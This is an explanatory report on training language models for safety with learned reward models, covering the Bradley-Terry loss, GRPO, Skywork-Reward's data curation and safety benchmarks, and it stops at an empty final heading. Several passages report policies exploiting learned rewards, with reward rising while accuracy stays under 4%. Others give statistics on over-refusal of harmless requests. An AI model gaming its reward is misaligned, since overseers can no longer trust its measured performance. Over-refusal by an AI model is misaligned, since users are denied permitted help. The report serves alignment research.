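# Training language models for safety on a single learned reward model

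## How a reward model trains a language model to be safe

Developers of chat assistants first train a language model to continue text, and then train it to answer requests the way they want, which includes declining to help with a fraud or a weapon. Nobody can write that behaviour down as a program, but picking the better of two answers is much easier. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore starts with people comparing pairs of answers. A second neural network, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model, which researchers call the policy during this training, then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

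The early standard recipe came from InstructGPT, a model OpenAI published in 2022. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists its three steps: fine-tuning on roughly 10,000 example answers, training a reward model on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Newer recipes have many more stages, but preference-trained reward models still appear in them. For instance, the last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training combined such reward models with automatic checks of answers to reasoning problems.

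Suppose a user asks for an email that impersonates a bank and gets people to type in their passwords. The policy produces two answers, a refusal and the email, and an annotator marks the refusal as better. (When the annotator is another language model, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) The training record contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. It usually omits how strongly the annotator preferred the refusal, and why. Meta's Llama 2 team added the strength of each preference to the loss, but Lambert notes that the Llama 3 team dropped this after seeing diminishing gains.

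### From a comparison to a score

A reward model usually starts as a language model. Engineers replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small linear layer that outputs a single number. The new layer's input is the network's internal representation of the prompt and the answer, typically read at the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word). For a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, that representation is a list of 4,096 numbers, according to the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026). The linear layer multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results.

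To train this network, engineers need a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, with $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one. The predicted probability that the annotator prefers $y_c$ is

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

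and the loss for that comparison is $-\log P$, using the natural logarithm. Suppose the refusal scores 2 and the phishing email scores 0. The gap is 2, the predicted preference for the refusal is 0.88, and the loss is about 0.13. Other gaps give these values:

| Score of refusal minus score of email | Predicted preference for refusal | Loss | Size of the push on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
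| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The last column is the absolute value of the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap. The gradient is about seven times as large for a pair in the wrong order by 2 points as for a pair in the right order by 2 points, so the comparisons that the network still gets wrong influence training most. Each update changes weights throughout the network, so it also shifts the scores of similar answers to similar requests. This lets the reward model score answers that no annotator has seen, but it can also make those scores wrong.

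The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. If we add 10 to both, the refusal has 12 and the email has 10, but the gap is still 2 and the loss is still 0.13. Both Lambert and Liu et al. make this point, the survey in statistical terms: pairwise data identify only reward differences. Because each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, the added constant could even differ from prompt to prompt without changing the loss. So a score of zero does not mark the border between safe and unsafe, and a phishing email with a score of 10 is not safer than a soup recipe with a score of 3. The scores only show how the answers to one prompt rank and roughly how lopsided each preference is.

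The network described so far is a discriminative reward model. It uses a linear layer on a language model to output one number per response, without writing any text. Skywork-Reward, an open family of reward models from Skywork AI, is an example. A generative reward model is a language model that judges responses by writing text, such as a verdict, a grade or a token naming the better response, often after written reasoning. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic version that is trained to predict the annotator's label as a token, and whose output must be converted into a number before reinforcement learning can use it.

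### From a score to a change in the policy

With the reward model finished and frozen, the policy starts to train on fresh prompts. The obvious objective would be the highest possible average score. But the reward model is imperfect, and a policy free to go anywhere can end up in strange text that happens to score well, so developers charge it for moving away from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

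Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the copy's. It is zero when both give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the copy rarely gave. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that movement.

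This objective has an exact solution, which Liu and colleagues derive: the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. The phishing request makes it concrete. Pretend that only the two answers exist, that the starting model refuses 30% of the time, and that the refusal scores 2 points more than the email. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of refusing go up by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$ and the trained policy refuses 76% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$ it refuses 96% of the time, and with $\beta = 2$ only 54%. The reward model is the same in all three cases and ranks the two answers correctly in all three. How safe the policy becomes also depends on the size of the gap relative to $\beta$, and on how often the starting model refused in the first place. (Adding a constant to both scores again changes nothing, because it cancels when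 the probabilities are scaled to sum to one.)

Nobody can compute this solution over all possible texts, so training approaches it in small steps. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores the complete text, and the update makes that answer more or less likely according to how much better or worse it was than expected. This surplus is the advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains an additional network to supply the expectation. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced with a mathematics model, does without that network. It samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average:

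$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the phishing request: a refusal with advice on recognising such emails (score 3), a bare refusal (2), the email (0), and the email with tips on getting past spam filters (−1). The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.58, which gives advantages of +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. The exact figures depend on the convention for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) mentions. Dividing by $G-1$ instead of $G$ changes +1.26 to +1.10. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, so the update makes every token in the two refusals more likely. As in PPO, a clipping rule switches off the update for a token once its probability has moved a set distance in the intended direction.

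Subtracting the mean removes any constant, which has an awkward consequence for safety. Suppose the policy never refuses a harder prompt, and its four harmful answers score −1, −2, −4 and −5.

| Rank in the group | Scores, two refusals and two harmful answers | Scores, four harmful answers | Advantage in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1 | +1.26 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | +0.63 |
| 3 | 0 | −4 | −0.63 |
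| 4 | −1 | −5 | −1.26 |

The mildest harmful answer is reinforced exactly as much as the best refusal was. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that unsafe responses can get positive advantages in this way. Reinforcing the mildest harmful answer may still help a little if it moves the policy closer to refusing, or it may only teach the policy to write vaguer phishing emails. Either way, GRPO cannot reinforce a refusal that the policy did not sample.

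If the policy answers a prompt safely with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers contains both safe and unsafe ones with probability $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, this is 99% at $p = 0.5$, 34% at $p = 0.05$ and 8% at $p = 0.01$. Chen and colleagues trained reasoning models (models that write out their reasoning before answering) with a reward that was simply safe or unsafe, and found that half of the eight-answer groups were entirely unsafe. In such a group, all eight rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives the same mechanism as the likely reason GRPO learned in its experiments only after the prompt set grew, but it does not report how many groups had zero advantage.

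A discriminative reward model rarely gives two different answers exactly the same score, so it mostly avoids this stall. But it can turn tiny differences into large updates. Four nearly identical refusals with scores of 2.02, 2.01, 1.99 and 1.98 also get advantages of about +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the differences. A spread of 0.04, which could well be noise in the reward model, then moves the policy as much as the spread of 4 between a helpful refusal and a working fraud. Lambert describes the underlying bias for questions with little variation in correctness, and a variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division.

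The score can also improve answers without changing the policy. In best-of-n, the policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. If the policy refuses the phishing request 30% of the time and the reward model scores every refusal above every harmful answer, best-of-4 returns a refusal 76% of the time and best-of-16 does so 99.7% of the time. The condition on the reward model's scores matters a great deal, because a larger $n$ also makes it more likely that the reward model scores one of the answers too high.

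### When the score is the only signal

A reward model is the sole training signal when its score is the only reward in the objective, apart from the penalty for drifting from the starting model. This definition applies only to the reinforcement learning stage, so the policy may already have gone through supervised fine-tuning on safe answers. PPO's additional network adds no other signal because it only predicts the same reward. A set-up does not qualify if developers add a rule-based check, a second reward model, or a separate loss that trains the policy to copy reference answers. The reinforcement learning stage of *InvThink* (2025) roughly fits the definition. It uses GRPO, and the reward for each sample is one safety score computed on the final answer.

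If the single reward model scores some kind of harmful answer too high, no other term in the objective specifically discourages that kind of answer. The KL penalty discourages all changes from the starting model, whether good or bad.

Training on mathematics usually replaces the reward model with a check of the answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the typical reward: 1 if the policy's answer is equivalent to the reference answer, 0 otherwise. For code, a program can run the tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. GRPO works the same way with these rewards as with a reward model's scores, because it needs only one number per answer. But a verifiable reward records whether the answer matches the reference or passes the tests, while a reward model's score estimates what annotators would have preferred.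 Checkers can still have bugs, and a correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning.

The proxy reward is the score that training optimises, and the gold reward is the better standard that researchers use to check it, either human judgement or a stronger model used in place of human judgement. Liu and colleagues draw the same distinction between a learned reward $\hat r$ and a true utility $u$ that nobody observes directly. A reward model can match nearly all of its annotators' choices and still diverge from the gold reward on answers unlike those the annotators compared, and a policy keeps producing new kinds of answers during training.

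A checker for safety is hard to write because whether an answer is safe can depend on the request and its likely purpose. If an office manager asks for a sample phishing email for a staff training session, a good answer might contain almost the same text that the annotator rejected in the earlier example. No test on the words of the answer alone can separate the two cases, and reasonable people disagree about which requests are acceptable. *SafeGRPO* (2025) makes the general point that where correctness becomes subjective, rules alone are insufficient and evaluation often needs the judgement of people or language models, which is harder to scale and less consistent. Liu and colleagues likewise count safety among the goals that verifiable rewards do not directly encode.

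Some safety training does not need a reward model. *MedGuardBench* (2026) trains guardrail models, which label a medical exchange as safe or unsafe and name the type of risk. Its dataset already contains the right verdicts and risk labels, so a hand-written rule computes the reward. This works for that classification task, but an assistant that writes its own answers can produce an open-ended set of texts, most of which have no stored verdict.

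### Refusing and helping

A rule that rewards the policy whenever it refuses would be very easy to check, but it would produce an assistant that also refuses harmless requests. That assistant would still do very well on a test that contained only harmful requests. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and researchers often measure it with XSTest, a benchmark whose safe prompts resemble dangerous ones on the surface.

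Chen and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 before and after several kinds of safety training. A method called DirectRefusal cut its rate of harmful responses on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, from 54.0% to 0.6%, but raised over-refusal on XSTest from 0.4% to 50.0%. Plain GRPO reduced harmful responses to 7.7% and raised over-refusal to 25.6%. The effects varied by model. On Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from Alibaba, GRPO left over-refusal unchanged at 0.8%, but harmful responses on StrongREJECT rose from 8.3% to 32.0%.

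A reward model can learn from its training data to favor refusals regardless of the request. If every safety comparison pairs a harmful request with a preferred refusal, a network that only detects refusals gets every comparison right, and the problem doesn't show up in its loss. The data therefore also need comparisons in which the helpful answer is preferred, especially for requests that sound more harmful than they are. The policy's training prompts need a similar mix of harmful and harmless requests, or the policy will never receive a low score for refusing too much.

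Chen and colleagues define the goal as safety on harmful prompts plus usefulness on benign prompts, with usefulness multiplied by a weight that the developer chooses. A single learned reward model has no such weight. The balance between refusing and helping depends on the comparisons in the training data, so a developer who wants to change this balance has to change the data or train on a different mix of prompts.

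An evaluation can also hide the balance between harmful responses and over-refusal by averaging them into one score. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports harmful-response rates on three benchmarks and the over-refusal rate on XSTest, and uses the unweighted average of the four as its safety score. Chen and colleagues average the same four. DirectRefusal improved the DeepSeek model's average from 39.1% to 28.9% (lower is better), even though the model now refused half of the harmless XSTest prompts.

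## How Skywork-Reward was built

Skywork AI, part of Kunlun Inc., released its first Skywork-Reward models in 2024 and a second generation, called V2, in 2025. Both generations are standard discriminative reward models trained on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. Skywork AI put most of its work into choosing the comparisons, so if the models score some kinds of responses too high, the training pairs are the first place to look for the cause.

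### The first version

At the time, other teams were training reward models on several hundred thousand to over a million pairs. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tried to get better results with fewer. (This Liu works at Skywork and is not the Liu of the statistical survey.) They collected about 378,000 pairs from seven public datasets and kept 81,973.

| Source | Pairs kept | Who wrote the answers | Who or what judged them, as listed by the team |
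|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People and six language models | People |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | Eight language models | People |
| Four Magpie datasets | 59,539 | Llama 3 and 3.1 models | ArmoRM, an earlier reward model |

Magpie supplies 73% of the pairs, and half of those are mathematics problems. Llama models wrote both the questions and the answers. ArmoRM's scores determined which answer in each pair counted as better and which pairs were kept. Liu and colleagues kept the top 30% in mathematics and in coding, and the top 10% of everything else. They noticed that ArmoRM often rated answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama above answers from 70-billion-parameter ones. They suspected a bias and manually subtracted 0.1 or 0.05 from the scores of the weaker models' datasets. They could catch this error because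 they already had a view about which model was stronger, but any ArmoRM error that nobody had a reason to expect went into the training data.

The safety data come from WildGuardMix, which labels each prompt as harmful or benign and each response as a refusal or as compliance. The team used these labels to build comparisons, marking the refusal as better for a harmful prompt and the compliant answer as better for a benign one. Nobody had to compare the two answers in a pair. This rule doesn't distinguish a curt refusal from one with useful advice, and the data don't cover partial help.

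Liu and colleagues then filtered the safety pairs twice. An early version of the reward model, trained on the other datasets, already did well on plain harmful and benign requests, so they dropped those and kept only the adversarial ones, in which a harmful request is disguised or an innocent one looks dangerous. On their internal validation set, adding all of the adversarial pairs hurt the model's general preferences more than it helped safety, so they kept only those the earlier model had already ranked correctly. According to Skywork's model card for the revised version, the 27-billion-parameter model did this scoring for both model sizes.

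This last filter is worrying for safety training because it removed every pair that the model ranked in the wrong order, and those pairs influence training most. The remaining pairs could widen score gaps that were already in the right direction, but they could not directly fix a case where the model scored a working phishing email above the refusal because the request came wrapped in a story. Some of the discarded pairs probably had wrong labels, and dropping those would help, but Liu and colleagues do not separate them from correctly labelled pairs that the model misranked. They report that the remaining pairs improved safety scores with almost no loss elsewhere, but the model may still fail on the same disguises as before.

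The team started from two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-27B-it, and trained them for two passes over the data. They also tried seven alternatives to the plain Bradley-Terry loss. None beat it on average, although the closest came within 0.1 points.

The maintainers of RewardBench, a widely used test for reward models, told the Skywork team that about 5,000 Magpie prompts might overlap with the test. For version 0.2, the team removed 4,957 pairs and retrained both models. The models' scores rose by about half a point, although removing leaked test data would normally lower them. Liu and colleagues guess that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with the benchmark's. The team did not change the WildGuardMix pairs.

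The scale of these scores is arbitrary, as an example in Skywork's model card shows. For a right and a wrong answer to a small arithmetic problem, the 27B model gives scores of 0.56 and −8.5, and the 8B model gives 13.69 and −9.19. Both rank the right answer higher, but the gap is 9.1 for the 27B model and 22.9 for the 8B model. A developer who replaces the 27B model with the 8B model without changing the KL coefficient $\beta$ could therefore train a policy under much stronger pressure to increase its reward. GRPO mostly avoids this problem because it rescales rewards within each group.

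### How V2 collects and checks its labels

For the second generation, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced SynPref-40M, a collection of 40 million public preference pairs from more than 40 sources. Language models wrote the prompt, the responses or both in over 99% of the pairs. The team kept 26 million. They used the 80,000 pairs of v0.2 as a seed, processed fewer than a million more in a first stage with human annotators, and processed the rest automatically in a second stage.

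Before anyone judges a pair of responses, language models describe the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, and which qualities the user would want, and they write an instruction for judging that pair. Human annotators check and edit this description, then decide which response is better. They may use search engines and other language models, for example to run code, but must make the final decision themselves. These pairs form the gold set. Language models label a larger silver set, which is used to train the reward model. The gold set is used to find the reward model's errors.

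The first stage repeats this process eight times. In each round, the team trains a reward model on the silver pairs, tests it on the gold pairs, and then searches the unlabelled pool for pairs that resemble the ones it got wrong or was unsure about. The search compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the conversation and its description. Let $p$ be the probability that the reward model gives to the response the annotator preferred. The number of similar pairs to fetch is

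$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. In terms of score gaps, the rule works out like this:

| Preferred score minus other score | $p$ | Similar pairs fetched |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 8 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 1 |

Suppose the gold set contains a request for the bank email "for a scene in a novel". The annotator preferred an answer without a usable email, but the reward model scores the other answer higher. The search then fetches eight similar pairs for labelling, whereas the 2024 filter discarded such mistakes. But the search starts from pairs that humans have checked, so if the gold set contains no request disguised as fiction, the team never sees the error and the search fetches no similar pairs.

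Language models label the fetched pairs. Each prompt includes up to eight similar gold pairs with their human labels as examples. Each model labels a pair several times. The team takes each model's most common answer, then combines these answers across models so that no single model's bias decides the label. The team also randomises the order of the two responses in each pair.

Liu and colleagues describe two filters for the second stage, which involves no human labelling. The first uses the best reward model from stage one. If that model gives the originally preferred response a probability above 0.5, the pair is kept without further checks. Otherwise, language models judge the pair again with the help of gold examples. The second filter uses a separate "gold" reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. It keeps a pair if the original label agrees with the gold model and with either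 the best reward model or the language-model judges. About 5 million pairs passed without any new labelling.

The final training used the same Bradley-Terry loss as in 2024. The team started from Qwen3 and Llama 3 models and trained seven reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the 26 million pairs. For an eighth, experimental model, the team added pairs from the discarded 14 million, with their preferred and rejected responses swapped.

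### Which parts of the curation mattered

An earlier version of the collection, with 16 million pairs, provides the clearest evidence that curation matters. The scores below are averages over general reward model benchmarks, taken after the seed data and after the eighth round of stage one.

| Training data | Seed | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no curation | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and the best reward model, no human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
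| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus pairs with swapped labels | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Uncurated data barely helped, and adding another 12 million uncurated pairs in stage two did not improve on the seed model. Liu and colleagues report that human guidance adds 8 to 9 points, which is the difference when both versions include swapped pairs (83.0 with guidance, 74.5 without). When neither includes them, the difference is about 5 points. The team could not run the version without human guidance through stage two, so it is not known whether the difference would persist there.

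Two smaller experiments covered a single round. In one, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could easily be noise, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models similar gold examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with plain language-model labelling.

The other experiment compared annotation methods, starting from a model that scored 71.0. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had the written descriptions, and 3.2 when they followed the full protocol, which included search engines and language models. Each group of labels covered a different subset of the data, and the team had found that models trained on these subsets could differ by up to 0.6 points anyway. The 0.4-point gain from unaided annotators is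 therefore hard to distinguish from no effect. The 3.2-point gain is well outside that range, but it reflects good tools and detailed instructions as well as human judgement.

The team does not report the effect on safety separately for any of these experiments. One result in the appendix hints at how narrow safety data can be. The team trained a reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets or mixtures, and the one trained only on harmlessness and red-teaming comparisons from HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, came last by more than 10 points. It agreed with human preferences in general chat only 42% of the time, which is below chance. A general reward model needs more than harmlessness data, but in a large mixture the other data can weaken the effect of the safety pairs.

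### Who makes the safety judgements

Liu and colleagues report that people fully verified at most 500,000 pairs in V2's data, about 2% of the final set. The real number may be lower, because fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for roughly nine months, or around 80,000 to 120,000 in total. Information seeking and coding make up 73% of the published task breakdown. The breakdown has no safety category, so readers cannot tell how often a person judged whether an answer was too dangerous to give.

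The annotation process makes this worse because annotators prioritized pairs that the descriptions marked as objective and uncontroversial, and discarded pairs they could not decide. This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but hard safety questions, such as the office manager's request for a sample phishing email, are often controversial. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people differ on how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, and that a single reward model may not capture such differences.

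Language models label the remaining pairs, and they are less accurate on subjective choices. When the team relabelled gold pairs, language models on their own matched the human label on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. With human-labelled examples and the similarity search, the figures rose to 93% and 84%. The labelling models include versions of Claude and GPT, which were trained to follow their developers' rules on refusals. Those rules probably influence the labels, and a reward model trained on the labels would pass that influence on to any policy it trains.

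The first filter of stage two could also entrench errors that the reward model already has. For example, a public dataset might label the answer with the phishing email as preferred because the request mentions a novel. If the reward model also scores that answer higher, the pair enters the training set without review. If the label is right and the reward model is wrong, the disagreement triggers a review, so the error may be corrected. The filter also treats a probability of 0.51 the same as 0.99. The second filter's gold reward model should catch some of these cases, but only if its human-checked data included this kind of request.

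There is decent evidence that the filters help overall. The team asked people to judge random samples of filtered pairs. With both reward models, people agreed with 86% of the labels that the filter kept and 92% of the labels that it swapped. With the best stage-one model alone, agreement was 78% and 79%, and with the 2024 8B model alone, it was 69% and 57%. Even with both models, people disagreed with 14% of the kept labels, and these figures are averages over all kinds of pairs. If a certain kind of disguised request makes up one pair in a thousand, the filter could mislabel all of them and the 86% would barely change.

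### One error in many models

Comparing several reward models and trusting the answers on which they agree guards against such errors less reliably than developers might hope, because many of the models are related. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or were trained on very similar data. The common source was largely their own 2024 release.

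Suppose two reward models each score 10% of harmful answers too high. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1% of harmful answers, and the second model is a valuable check. If they learned their errors from the same training pairs, both could be wrong on the same 10%, and the second model adds nothing. Real models fall between these cases, and shared training data moves them closer to the second. Even a much larger model may not be independent. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B shares training-data sources with Skywork's 8B model, and takes this into account when the two show similar patterns.

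Checking Skywork-Reward with a different type of model doesn't necessarily help either. Skywork also offers generative judges, called Skywork-Critic, but it trained them partly on a cleaned selection from the sources of the 2024 dataset, including the adversarial WildGuard pairs. They will probably make some of the same mistakes as Skywork-Reward.

### Skywork models as the training reward

The V2 appendix reports a direct test of these models as training rewards. The team trained two policies, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with reinforcement learning and varied the reward model. They took the set-up from an earlier paper but selected their own hard prompts from the preference pool. The table gives the average over four benchmarks of open-ended chat and instruction following.

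| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| RL with Skywork-Reward 8B v0.2 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| RL with Skywork-Reward 27B v0.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| RL with V2, 4B (Qwen3) | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| RL with V2, 8B (Llama 3.1) | 40.9 | 52.3 |
| The developer's own chat version | 40.2 | 51.2 |

V2 did better than v0.2 for both policies, and the policies trained with its 8B model slightly beat the developers' own chat versions. The older 8B model left the Llama policy below the fine-tuned one, even though it scores within half a point of the 4B V2 model on RewardBench. It improved the Qwen policy by almost 6 points, so a reward model that works for one policy may fail for another. The prompts came from the pool behind V2's own training data, so the test may favour V2 somewhat. Liu and colleagues did not include a safety benchmark, so the results only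 support using V2 to train for general chat quality.

Very few published papers document safety training with a Skywork-Reward model. Recent safety work tends to use specialised scorers, often more than one:

- *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) scores harmful prompts with a safety model such as IBM's Granite Guardian, and benign prompts with a separate model for refusals.
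- *GD$^2$PO* (2026) uses one reward model for helpfulness and one for safety, both trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for the two.
- *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses a moderation service for harmful prompts and, for harmless ones, a discriminative reward model named GRM.

*Reward Under Attack* (2026) trains policies on a Skywork process reward model, which scores reasoning, and finds that the reward rises above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeds 4%. Despite the similar name, this is a different model from Skywork-Reward, so the result does not carry over directly.

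The closest documented case is *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a general training recipe from Amazon for a model with 106 billion parameters. The last of its eight stages used GRPO with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B as the reward. The team included this stage partly because no earlier one had explicitly checked final answers for harmful content. They placed it last because a learned reward is especially easy to exploit, and starting late limits how long the policy trains against it.

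In this set-up, the reward model is almost the only training signal. The only other element of the reward that Chang and colleagues describe is a length penalty, which lowers the score of overlong answers and carries no information about harm. They apply it only to positive scores, a slightly odd choice because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry model has no meaning. Answers in HH-RLHF, the dataset that supplied the 75,815 training prompts, scored −4.2 on average when preferred and −8.4 when rejected. If the policy's own long answers also score below zero, the penalty does not affect them.

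The team chose the prompts after some trial and error. Training on HH-RLHF damaged coding and instruction following before the team removed examples with empty or degenerate responses. With prompts from HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning got worse, and the team concluded that the reward model could not score those prompts reliably. In the final run, the win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult chat prompts with responses judged by Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 83.1% to 89.1%, and from 38.6% to 53.0% for creative writing. Chang and colleagues wanted this stage to make answers harmless as well as helpful, but their evaluation does not test for harmful responses or over-refusal.

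## What reward model benchmarks show about safety judgements

Most of the published evidence on how well reward models judge safety comes from benchmarks that test the reward model directly, without training a policy. Each test item contains a prompt and a set of answers, and the reward model has to give the right answer the highest score. This takes far less compute than a training run, but the result depends heavily on which answers the benchmark's designers chose to compare.

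### What counts as a correct safety judgement

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) has 740 safety items, each with a prompt and two answers. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the chosen answer higher than the rejected one, by any margin. In 490 items the chosen answer is a refusal. The other 250 use safe prompts from XSTest, and the chosen answer is the helpful one. A reward model that always scored refusals higher would therefore get 66%, while guessing would give 50%.

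*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 450 safety prompts with four answers each, which lowers the score from guessing to 25%. In every item, the correct answer declines the request and the other three comply. For example, when a user asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, the correct answer is a refusal that mentions infections and scarring. The crude refusal detector that got 66% on RewardBench would get close to 100% here, so this test can't reveal whether a reward model favours refusals too much. Many items are probably also quite clear-cut. The team left out some contested categories, and most recent language models already refuse these requests, so the team needed deliberately unsafe models and simple jailbreaks to get enough bad answers.

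*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) grades answers more finely. It uses 1,021 harmful prompts, mostly from real conversations. For each prompt, GPT-4 lists up to five features that a harmless answer should have, then grades each answer from 1 to 5 by how many of them it has. In the pairwise test, the reward model must score the higher-graded of two answers above the other. In the best-of-n test, it must score a winning answer above every losing answer, of which there are at least two.

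RMB can rank a refusal below an answer that offers guidance. In one item, someone asks how to find an ex-partner's new address and phone number. One answer refuses in a single line, while the other urges respect for the ex-partner's privacy and then suggests a lawyer, mutual friends, public records or a private investigator for people with legitimate reasons. RMB's label favours the longer answer because Zhou and colleagues prefer guidance when two answers are equally harmless. This label is debatable, since the suggestions about records and investigators are dangerous if the person asking is a stalker.

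*RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether a reward model can ignore style. According to Malik and colleagues, it reuses RewardBench's prompts and varies the style and length of the answers. At the hardest of its three levels, style favours the wrong answer. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scores 88.9% at the easiest level and 42.1% at the hardest, which is worse than guessing. The 8B V2 model based on Llama 3.1 scores 97.0% and 86.5%. These figures, from Liu and colleagues at Skywork, combine all subjects, so they don't show how much style affects safety judgements.

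### Why one model scores 96.9 and 59.9

The same 27B model gets 96.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, the highest safety score among the top models that Malik and colleagues list. It gets 59.9% on RMB's best-of-n test for harmlessness. The difference probably comes from the kinds of answers in each comparison. The number of answers does not explain it, because both tests require the correct answer to beat several others.

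Suppose a reward model gives a score of 3 to a bare refusal of the phishing request, 2 to a refusal with advice on recognising such emails, and 0 or less to the phishing email.

| Test | Correct answer | Other answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Bare refusal (3) | Three versions of the email (0, −1, −1) | Correct |
| RMB, pairwise | Refusal with advice (2) | Email (0) | Correct |
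| RMB, pairwise | Refusal with advice (2) | Bare refusal (3) | Wrong |
| RMB, best-of-n | Refusal with advice (2) | Email (0) and bare refusal (3) | Wrong |

This reward model never scores a harmful answer above a refusal, so it gets everything right on RewardBench 2. But it gets only half of the RMB pairs right and fails the best-of-n item.

The first Skywork models learned safety from almost the same comparison that RewardBench 2 uses, which doesn't distinguish a curt refusal from a useful one. An experiment by Malik and colleagues suggests that Skywork's data helps a lot on RewardBench 2. They used each of five 7B and 8B chat models to train two reward models, one on 270,000 pairs from Tulu, an open model project, and one on Skywork's 80,000 pairs. Skywork's data gave the higher safety score all five times, by 5 to 9 points.

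The first version of the 27B model, which used the same safety pairs, scores 94.2% on RewardBench 2 safety, 72.1% on RMB's harmlessness pairs and 56.1% on RMB's best-of-n lists. The larger drop, 22.1 points from RewardBench 2 to the RMB pairs, coincides with a change in the kind of answers being judged, even though the RMB pairs contain only two answers.

The RMB categories show the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues write that a request about violent crime should get a hard refusal, while a prompt about self-harm needs care as well. The first 27B version gets 67.8% of the best-of-n lists right for violent crimes and 66.2% for hate, but only 48.0% for privacy, 47.4% for suicide and self-harm, and 47.1% for intellectual property. Each of these categories has about 80 to 130 lists, so a difference of a few points could be noise, but a gap of 20 points is unlikely to be chance.

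If this explanation is right, a policy trained on the 27B reward model would learn to refuse dangerous requests but get poor guidance on what to say to someone in a crisis. A developer who looked only at the 96.9% figure would not expect that weakness.

### Discriminative and generative models on the same tests

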